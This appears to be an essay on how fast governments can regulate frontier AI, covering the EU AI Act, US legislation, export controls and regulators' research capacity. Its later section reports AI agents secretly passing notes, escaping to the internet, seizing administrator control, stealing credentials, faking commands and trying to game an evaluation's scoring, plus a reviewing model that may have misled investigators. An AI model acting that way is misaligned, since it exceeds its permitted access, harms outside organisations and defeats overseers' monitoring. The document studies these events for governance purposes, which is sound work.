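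Liability has serious limits as a substitute for tracking. Bengio and colleagues point out that victims often cannot trace a harm to a specific design choice, and that developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told AFP that "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible if a developer sells a model to another company and the model then hacks a website. Compensation also comes after the harm is done, and no company could pay for the damage from an epidemic.

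Neutral wording has a different weakness, since someone must still decide what it covers. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky warned that the Act's broad definition of an AI system may not cover what agents do on their own. Bennett Moses does not claim that neutral law never needs to change, and her earlier work lists the ways new technology can leave existing rules uncertain, badly targeted or obsolete. Her argument shows that legislators should rarely write technical detail into statutes, which greatly reduces the number of laws that need frequent revision. Courts and agencies still have to understand the new technology when they apply the old words to it.

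### The cost of acting too fast

The third premise counts against hasty rules as much as against outdated ones. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", similar to Collingridge's, in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work. CFG wants faster governance, but worries that the AI Act was premature and could lock institutions into a course that does not match how AI develops.

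Governing faster can also reduce legitimacy. One expert in a European survey observed that democratic decisions are slow because every group in society must be heard. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, cite legal scholars who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, less accountable and less stable than ordinary law.

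These two complaints call for opposite remedies. The June order locked nothing in because officials could easily drop it, but outsiders had no proper chance to examine or contest the decision. A statute gives them that chance but is much harder to correct. Governments can get some of the benefits of both if the legislature sets the goal and the limits of an agency's power, and the agency revises the technical details in public. This also has a drawback. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the AI Act as a space for perpetual experiment and regulatory learning, and argues that this creates instability. Companies can probably cope with a test that changes twice a year if they know in advance who may change it and on what grounds. They would have more reason to object if the goal of the law changed that often.

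### Can existing procedures adapt in time?

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked European specialists about a version of the fourth premise. They used a policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds designed to bring out disagreements and the reasons for them. In April 2024 they invited 203 people, and 29 took part in at least one of two rounds. The first round drew 22 responses: eight from academics, seven from NGOs and think tanks, five from policymakers and two from industry. The second drew 19, including twelve from first-round respondents.

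The first questionnaire contained the statement that AI development over the next ten years "will be too fast for governments to keep up, resulting in regulatory gaps." Of the respondents, 81% considered this likely (45%) or very likely (36%), 18% were neutral, and nobody thought it unlikely. Most (86%) also called such an outcome undesirable or very undesirable.

One respondent disagreed in a written comment. The respondent conceded that regulation lags behind innovation but called this "an old argument and not universally true", citing the technology-neutral GDPR and AI Act as counterexamples. The respondent argued that regulation exists to set out the values new technologies must respect, so the technology should adapt to the law.

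In the second round, 18 participants rated what would keep European AI regulation flexible and up to date. A score of 90 would mean that everyone chose the highest rating.

| Measure | Score out of 90 | Rated somewhat or very important |
|---|---|---|
| Enough resources for the AI Office and national authorities | 80 | 84% |
| Updates through implementing and delegated acts | 71 | 78% |
| A technology-neutral definition of AI systems | 65 | 61% |
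| The risk-based approach | 65 | 61% |
| Standards developed with industry | 64 | 55% |
| National regulatory sandboxes and test-beds | 61 | 50% |

Implementing and delegated acts let the Commission fill in or amend details of a law without reopening the whole text. Sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision, came last, though they are among the EU's favourite tools for flexible regulation. The respondents considered staff and the power to make small updates more important than experimental methods.

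The survey records opinions among people who work on AI policy, so it cannot show that governments will fail. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the small share of industry respondents may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation. They also did not ask participants to reconsider their first answers, as Delphi studies usually do, so the 81% does not show that opinions converged after debate. The ranking of resources above drafting is more interesting than the 81%, because it suggests that a government could improve matters without passing laws any faster.

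### Laws that nobody passed

Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart offer a different diagnosis, which they call "regulatory debt." A government accumulates this debt when it stretches laws written for other purposes and industries to cover a new technology, instead of passing suitable ones. They borrow the idea from "technical debt," a term the programmer Ward Cunningham used in 1992 for the shortcuts that engineers accept to finish software on time, which make later work more expensive.

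Their main example is American privacy law. In 1973 a federal advisory committee recommended banning secret databases and letting people see and correct their own records. Congress wrote these principles into the Privacy Act of 1974, but applied them only to federal agencies. It then legislated one sector or scandal at a time. For instance, it passed the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 after a reporter found out which films a Supreme Court nominee had rented. Congress has had more than fifty years to extend the 1973 principles to companies in general, so slow procedure cannot explain why it hasn't.

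Europe's missing liability rules fit the same diagnosis. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Euronews, 2025). Three months later a parliamentary committee voted 32 to 15 for an opinion rejecting the text, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. After the accidents of 2026, lawmakers asked the Commission to revive the proposal, but the Commission defended the withdrawal, according to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. The EU had a draft before the accidents but lacked a majority for it.

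Ramzanali and Lenhart are right that much of what people call a pacing problem is political disagreement, which faster procedures would not remove. But their diagnosis does not explain the compute threshold, which the EU did pass and which began to become less effective within months. Regulatory debt also makes the fourth premise more plausible, since a government without general rules on data, competition or product safety has more to build each time AI changes. Ramzanali and Lenhart propose a new expert agency to enforce safety testing, but that agency would also need to keep its tests current.

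### Which reading of "keep pace" survives

The argument does not show that all of governance must change as fast as capabilities. Premise 2 holds for tests, numerical thresholds and the interpretation of older legal terms. It mostly fails for the aims of legislation, because the harms that legislators want to prevent change far more slowly than the models do. Durable wording is therefore better suited to statutes than to tests and thresholds.

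The version of the argument that best withstands the objections is that a rule must take effect before a particular severe harm occurs. In practice, a limit on how far governance lags behind AI can substitute for that requirement. The third premise is strongest for such harms, and neither slow adoption nor liability protects much against them. Governments can still take years over questions such as copyright or AI in schools, where they can repair a mistake.

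## How long governments take to act, and why

The governance cycle is the time from noticing a development in AI to having a rule or decision about it in force. Officials first notice that something has changed or gone wrong, then work out what it means, decide what to do, and implement the decision, which can require technical standards, guidance and new staff. Enforcement is a fifth stage, because a rule can apply for a year or more before anyone has the power to punish a company for breaking it.

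Darren Jones, a British member of Parliament who worked on technology policy, told the New York Times that governments think "in time scales of years, not weeks or months." His comment appears in Satariano and Kang's *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* (September 2026, also carried by The Indian Express), which draws on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts. Satariano and Kang blame the delay on national politics, limited technical knowledge, rivalry between countries and the fear of losing an economic race. To see which of these matters most, we need to know how long each stage of government action takes.

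| Case | Noticing | Understanding | Deciding | Implementing | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | after the proposal of early 2021 | during the negotiations | June 2024 | duties from 2 August 2025 | powers from 2 August 2026, first requests on 24 August |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | before early 2021 | proposal in early 2021 | June 2024 | duties from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | – |
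| EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent | by January 2026 | investigation of Grok from January 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 2 December 2026 | – |
| ISO/IEC standard on AI risk | – | four to five years, together with deciding | see left | voluntary | none |
| US bill on safety testing | April 2026 | April to June 2026 | no vote by 1 December 2026 | – | – |
| US export controls on Anthropic's models | by 12 June 2026 | largely after the decision | 12 June, reversed on 30 June | 12 June | Anthropic complied the same day |
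| OpenAI agent in Australian Medicare files, 18 June 2026 | 10 September 2026 | – | – | – | – |

A dash marks a stage that has not begun, does not apply or has no known date.

### Learning about an incident

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. Officials could not have shortened that delay by working faster, because they did not know about the incident. At the recent pace of AI progress, 84 days is more than two-thirds of the time capabilities take to double.

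Knowledge was missing here, but the two dates do not show whether OpenAI detected the access late or reported it late. Developers sometimes don't know what their own models have done. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July without the company's knowledge. A legal duty to report incidents within a few days would prevent late reporting but do little about late detection, which depends on how closely developers monitor their agents.

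### The testing bill in Congress

American legislators noticed the next case almost at once. In April 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, read Anthropic's warning that its new model Mythos was too dangerous for the public. During votes that day she spoke on the House floor with Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI, and they quickly drafted a bill to require safety testing. The bill appears to be the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Five months after Trahan read the warning, the bill and dozens of other AI safety proposals had stalled.

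Lack of knowledge explains part of the delay. Representative Don Beyer guessed that perhaps 25 of about 430 House members were following AI policy seriously, and said most of the others lacked a technical background (MeriTalk's *Beyer Says Lawmakers Are Behind on AI Policy, Calls for Bipartisan Action*). Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes congressional staff who have to work on AI when their only direction is that their boss wants to "do something." Staff then get their information from company briefings, and Congress cannot match the salaries of the people who know most about frontier models.

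The testing bill had a sponsor who understood the technology and a text members could vote on, but Trahan told the New York Times that few colleagues shared her urgency. Some wanted to wait until after the November elections, and others did not want to restrict an industry that President Trump wanted to keep unregulated. Companies lobbied hard while members argued over details.

In September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, Representative Ted Lieu asked for the House to return for an emergency session. Speaker Mike Johnson refused. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said Congress should be careful not to "smother American innovation" and warned of losing the race to China. The main obstacle was political will. Johnson objected to regulation itself, so a better briefing on how the models work would probably not have changed his mind.

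### The outlook after the midterms

The November elections removed part of that obstacle. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

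Passing a law remains difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the Democrats will need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill, two-thirds of each chamber (67 senators and 290 representatives) must vote to override him, so the Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours who favours much stricter AI regulation, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes but is unlikely to get a veto-proof majority unless Congress greatly weakens the rules.

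Wiblin sees several ways to make progress without overriding a veto. Congress can pass measures with wide support in both parties, possibly including incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It can hold hearings and question company staff under oath, and the Senate can reject nominees for posts that matter for AI. Congress can also attach AI provisions to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. This looks promising for chip export controls, since Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding them to the defence bill. Wiblin would fund CAISSI, the federal testing centre, the same way.

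Internal rivalry could slow the majority as well. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI panel because it would intrude on their jurisdictions. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Among other changes, her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. That may please Democrats, but losing the bill's Republican co-author would make it harder to find Republican votes in the Senate. The states may well act first, because Democrats also won full control of six more state governments.

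Another incident might create enough political support to pass a law. Wiblin credits the Hugging Face attack and the protest resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, with building more support in Congress than anything else. He expects that winning over Trump or two-thirds of Congress would take something at least as shocking. He therefore wants people to draft good legislation now, because after a disaster the typical legislator in the debate will know less about AI and the public will be much angrier. This is sensible advice, but having a bill ready is not always enough. In 2026, Congress did not vote on the testing bill, even though it was ready before the Hugging Face attack.

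### The AI Act, from proposal to enforcement

The European Union got much further but took more than five years. The Commission proposed the AI Act in early 2021, about 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal dealt with technologies such as facial recognition, and legislators later revised it to cover general-purpose models. They adopted the Act in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August.

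The rules then took effect in stages, according to a timeline on Mondaq. Bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025, and duties for providers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The AI Office could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

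The 2026 amendment to the Act went through the same European procedure as the original in just over eight months, so the procedure alone probably doesn't explain the original's three years of negotiation. It requires Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, to agree on the same text. The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*), and the Council followed on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for high-risk systems would have begun.

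Those duties cover AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and postponing them was a main purpose of the amendment. They now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys. Amending a law is a smaller task than writing a new one, and the approaching deadline put unusual pressure on the negotiators. Still, the comparison suggests that formal procedure accounts for well under a year of the three years the original law took. Disagreement and changes in the technology during the talks probably account for the rest.

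The official explanation for the postponement is lack of preparation. The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) mentions delays in setting technical standards and in creating national authorities and assessment procedures. Member states were supposed to name their authorities by August 2025, but in June 2026 only nine of the 27 had fully done so, according to the trade site Forkast. The AI Office has also been short of staff, with only about 40 people in its AI safety unit. Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the Act who left the Commission in 2024, told the New York Times that officials' "goal was to pass the law and think about implementation later."

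Standards are slow for a different reason. International standards need broad agreement among national bodies, which takes time even when nobody opposes the project. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites an estimate by Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, that ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, took four to five years to develop their standard on AI risk management. He called this far too long, though ISO's records might give a somewhat different figure. Laws that rely on standards face the same delay, so legislators should commission the standards long before the legal duties begin.

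Political priorities also mattered. The Council of the EU's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules* presents the amendment as a step towards a more competitive Europe and part of a wider campaign to cut administrative burdens. But the amendment also made some rules stricter and quicker to take effect. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images made with its chatbot Grok appeared on the platform. Six months later, legislators had banned AI systems that make such images without consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December. They also halved the extra time providers got to label AI-generated content, from six months to three.

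Missing standards and staff were therefore real problems, but European governments had known the deadlines since 2024 and could have hired people earlier. They acted quickly on the sexual images because almost everyone wanted a ban. They are less sure about frontier AI. When Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, met senior officials in September 2026, they had not settled whether to regulate more strictly if other countries did not. Many governments are waiting for the United States and China to move first. Each government may want stricter rules in principle but fear the consequences of adopting them alone, and drafting rules faster would not remove that fear.

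### Two quick decisions

The US government moved far faster in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon had reported a way around the safeguards of Fable, the version meant for the public, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using the two models. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day to make sure it complied.

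The government decided first and did much of its analysis afterwards, reversing two stages of the cycle. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique and said that it exposed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Anthropic is hardly impartial, but the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, later said that his department had worked with the company for two weeks "to analyze and approve" Fable. Officials let selected American organisations use Mythos again in late June and lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

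Export law gave the department a power it could use at once, so neither procedure nor a lack of political will delayed it. But the law was poorly suited to the purpose, because it distinguishes users by nationality and the reported problem was a weakness in the model's safeguards. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts. The order also did not create a standing rule. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, OpenAI complained that such a process should not become the long-term default.

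The EU AI Office's first requests for information are the other quick case. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates them to 24 August, three weeks after the Office gained its powers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). An article on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that is too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, published the following weekend, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*.

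In some of the requests, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, what access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. In others, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The Office could send the requests so soon because the duties had already applied for a year, during which it had talked informally with many providers. The three weeks of action followed more than five years of legislation and preparation. A request is only the first step of enforcement. According to Euractiv, a company that doesn't reply receives a second request and may then face a fine.

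### Procedures meant to shorten the cycle

Governments have several ways to act without passing a new law each time. All of them move some power away from the legislature, and they differ in who receives it and who can check its use.

Legislatures can speed up regulation by delegating the details. The 2026 amendment, for example, lets the Commission reduce AI Act duties for products whose own safety rules already protect people equally well. Parliament and the Council can reject an EU delegated act but cannot amend it, which saves months of negotiation. American agencies can move faster still. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, while Congress was still discussing a permanent ban on such access. An interim rule usually takes effect before the public can comment, and a later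 administration can withdraw it more easily than a statute.

A code of practice mainly shortens implementation, because experts and companies can write one before formal standards are finished. More than 180 organisations had signed the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content by the time the labelling duties began. But companies often help write the codes they will have to follow, and no parliament votes on the text. This is easier to defend when the duties come from a law that also binds companies that refuse to sign, as the EU's labelling duties do.

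Sandboxes are supervised trials that can speed up governance by helping officials notice and understand problems. Officials can watch a product fail before customers rely on it, then use that evidence to write a rule. But the regulator works closely with a few firms and may come to see problems from their point of view, while competitors and the public see little of what it allows. Sandboxes also need skilled staff, and the EU has just postponed the deadline for its member states to set them up until August 2027.

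A sunset clause makes legislators return to a rule before it becomes badly outdated, but the rule ends if they don't act. In the US Senate, 41 members could usually block a renewal, so a minority could remove a safety rule that most senators still support. A duty to review a rule is less risky because the rule stays in force if nobody acts. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep the list of banned practices under review, and the amendment cites that duty when it explains the new ban on sexual images.

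The Commission also proposed linking the start date of the high-risk duties to readiness, but the legislators chose fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Waiting for readiness avoids enforcing a rule that nobody yet knows how to follow. It also gives great influence to whoever decides when things are ready, and companies that dislike the duties would have a reason to slow the standards down. With fixed dates, companies can plan and citizens can see when a government has missed its deadline. The legislators' choice was reasonable, though they will face the same problem if the standards are late again.

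Emergency powers save the most time and need the strictest limits. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Such a law would improve on the June export controls because it would state the grounds for an order and cover models that a developer uses only internally. Congress could also require written reasons, quick court review and automatic expiry after 30 days unless the Secretary renews the order. The June order lasted 18 days, so a 30-day limit would not have affected it. A requirement for written reasons would have been harder to meet, because someone in government would have had to assess the reported weakness before sending the letter.

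## Why governing frontier AI requires research

Before restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, US officials needed to know how dangerous a reported method of bypassing its safeguards was. Answering that question required new research, even if they needed the result within days. Someone had to try the method, compare the results with what other public models would reveal, and estimate how much an attacker would gain.

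The argument for giving governing bodies research capacity is that they must decide some questions that nobody has answered yet, and that developers hold most of the relevant evidence and have an interest in the result, since a bad finding can delay a product or invite regulation. Governing bodies could hire consultants if the answers were known, rely on university research if the evidence were public, or ask the developers if they had no stake in the answer.

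The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that wants a larger budget for CAISSI, lists several open questions, including whether foreign models contain backdoors that make them unsafe for critical infrastructure, and how capable a model with downloadable weights must be before it poses an unacceptable biosecurity risk. Research can answer only part of the second question, because what counts as unacceptable is a political judgement. The institute also says that competition leads companies to keep much of what they know secret, and that briefings to policymakers are rare and "sanitized".

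Research capacity matters once a governor is willing to act and needs to know what to do. It would not have gotten the testing bill through Congress, where the main obstacle was political.

### Research capacity and other abilities

Research capacity is the ability to find answers that nobody yet has, by running experiments or analysing raw data. It differs from general expertise, which lets an official explain how developers train a model and why a benchmark score may mislead. It also differs from administrative capacity, which is the ability to register companies, send them requests, keep to deadlines and impose fines. The EU AI Office used its administrative capacity when it sent its first requests for information in August. Officials must also understand other people's research well enough to notice when a developer's safety report relies on a weak test.

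Not every public body needs all four. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that ministries, courts and regulators monitor what AI models can do and review their own rules every three or six months. Most of these bodies could rely on findings from one central research institute, provided their own staff can interpret them.

### Two early proposals

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that governments should systematically measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. They wanted governments to do the core work in-house to keep it relevant to policy and build up skilled staff. Outside researchers could do specialised work as long as officials set the objectives and kept the data.

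Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without such a programme, new products would surprise policymakers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic fit this description well, as does the response to Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 a few months earlier. The Institute for Progress reports that the White House hastily set up a task force, and that the federal agency that protects critical infrastructure still lacked access to Mythos weeks after its release. Whittlestone and Clark also expected private companies to fund measurements that served their own commercial interests. This has come true only in part. Philanthropy provides most of METR's funding, but METR relies on the companies for access.

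Whittlestone and Clark asked only for the access an ordinary customer would get. This part of their proposal is now inadequate because customers cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally, and such a model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) turned the general idea into a detailed research agenda. It groups the work into six capacities: assessing AI systems, gaining access to them, verifying claims about them, securing them, translating policy goals into technical procedures, and monitoring the wider AI industry. Researchers can apply most of these to data, computing power, models or deployed products. The results can show where a government should intervene, help it choose between policies, or make a new policy possible. For example, a reliable way to test a model without seeing its weights would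 make outside audits easier.

Reuel and colleagues warn that many of the tools they discuss are hypothetical, and that solving every technical problem would not solve AI governance. Their chart of open problems has no separate heading for investigating incidents, which became urgent two years later.

### The research tasks

Taken together, these proposals and later practice suggest eight tasks. The requirements below are rough estimates.

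| Task | Question | People | Computing power | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | What can the best models do, and who has them? | analysts and engineers | low to moderate | public data and reports on unreleased models | continuous |
| Designing evaluations | What result would show that a model is dangerous? | AI researchers and subject specialists | moderate | several models for trial runs | months |
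| Running evaluations | What can this model do at its best? | engineers and expert readers | high | the model without safeguards, and its reasoning | days to weeks per model |
| Testing safeguards | How hard are the protections to bypass? | skilled attackers | moderate | the whole product, including non-public tools | after each major change |
| Verifying claims | Is the developer's statement true? | researchers and auditors | varies widely | records, raw results or the model | days to months |
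| Investigating incidents | What happened, and why? | AI and security researchers | high if there are many logs | logs, staff and the models involved | weeks |
| Forecasting | What will models be able to do in a few years? | statisticians and subject specialists | low | trend data, ideally including unreleased models | regular updates |
| Writing standards | What exactly must companies do? | engineers and lawyers | low to moderate | test results and industry data | months to years |

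Monitoring combines benchmark results, research papers and data on chips. Whittlestone and Clark note that inputs such as computing power and dataset size can sometimes give earlier warning than performance scores. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, argues that developers should have to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware. Otherwise a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Governments need little computing power to collect such reports, but they do need a law that requires developers to submit them.

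An evaluation should start from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a harm could occur. Testers then write tasks for the steps where AI could help. *The Closing Window* points out that this work is still early and that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. The Institute for Progress expects CAISSI to work with other agencies to design tests for biological and nuclear risks, and thinks a finished test can run for many years without a major update. That seems optimistic, since Claude Mythos Preview had reached the limit of METR's January 2026 tasks by May.

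An evaluation score depends partly on the testers' skill, because they have to try different tools, instructions and software around the model to draw out its full ability. According to the Institute for Progress, they must then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. The think tank proposes $84 million a year for CAISSI, including about $5.7 million for computing, which it sets at 8% of staff and overhead costs. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits on one six-day investigation, so about 14 such investigations would use up the year's computing budget.

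Government work since 2021 has produced its clearest results in testing safeguards. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) summarises OpenAI's account of this testing. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and demonstrated an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI had also been attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May 2025, with weekly exchanges and access to non-public tools. Although this account comes from OpenAI, companies have little reason to invent flaws in their products.

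Some of developers' claims can be verified only by repeating an experiment. For instance, OpenAI claims that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during a cybersecurity test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. To confirm this, a governing body would need to run the test many times both with and without that software and those instructions, because attacks would be rare when they are in place. Verifying other claims requires records. Reuel and colleagues discuss whether data that cloud companies already collect could reveal a large training run without exposing the customer's secrets. A customer could evade this check by splitting the work between several accounts or providers.

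Forecasters extend past trends, and use scenarios where the data are too thin to do so. Xavier describes OECD scenarios for 2030 that range from a plateau to faster progress, none of which the OECD could rule out. Under such uncertainty, policymakers can tie stricter controls to a warning sign instead of a date, but research is needed to find a sign that appears early enough. *The Closing Window* calls for governments to know when to act before AI can automate AI research. To know this, they need a test for partial automation.

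A failed export rule shows why standards need research too. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips, which it defined by technical limits. Nvidia's A800 complied with the limits but could still handle complex AI tasks, and it sold very well in China until the government tightened the rule a year later. Reuel and colleagues suggest studying how memory, processing speed and the connections between chips affect their usefulness for AI, so that a rule covers the right chips.

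### Who investigated the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented test of who can investigate an AI incident. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models independently compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the first signs appeared in May, when agents that should have worked separately began leaving one another notes in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. On 27 June there was a security alert, but the staff on duty saw no need to stop the evaluation. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. The responders took it offline and closed the known gaps,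 and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings.

AI agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). After a separate alert on 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. The two companies connected their cases only when they compared findings on 20 July.

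Three outsiders then examined the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, spent six days at the company over three visits, and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and they questioned nine of its researchers. METR took no payment apart from free computing credits.

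OpenAI had restricted access to the main model, so the investigators could not run it, nor could they search the company's systems themselves. They agreed to answer seven questions on matters such as which models took part, how the models reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the raw chains of thought. According to METR, OpenAI made no other redactions that mattered to the conclusions, except those noted in the report.

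About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the evaluation, ExploitGym, agents must break into software through a particular weakness and retrieve a string of data as proof. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved that way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

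METR and OpenAI differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and Fortune (2026) describe an attempt to find or steal the solutions. But METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the required strings. Their chains of thought show that they expected a second check on how they had obtained the strings, though OpenAI had not included one. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Hiding the solutions better would remove much of the temptation if OpenAI is right, but if METR is right, developers also need to remove impossible tasks and watch for attempts to manipulate the scoring.

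More data improved the investigation. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, the company supplied 1,196 from a broader search, some of which were also in the first set. To check coverage, the investigators picked 100 random messages and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked, though only in small experiments.

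The investigators could read only a fraction of this material themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and it made errors that the investigators sometimes noticed late. It had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. A government team would face the same problem unless it had much more time or a trustworthy model of its own.

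A regulator would probably also want to know whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the intrusion went and whether the planned remedies would work. METR's agreement covered none of this. The public answers come mainly from OpenAI, whose own Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review, according to OpenAI (2026). The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that in some judgement calls during drafting it tried not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders again.

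Governments had only a small visible role. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI told the European Commission about the incident before disclosing it publicly. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. OpenAI's list of participants in its response includes lawyers, security experts, affected companies and the two research organisations, but no government body.

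METR's investigation took 28 days from agreement to publication, so research of this kind can be fast enough. A government would need a team ready to start and the power to set the questions. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the company's investigation.

### How other regulators get their evidence

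Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must pay for clinical trials and submit the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency's scientists review the data and can refuse approval. Because the company has to persuade them, the FDA gets a great deal of evidence without running the trials itself.

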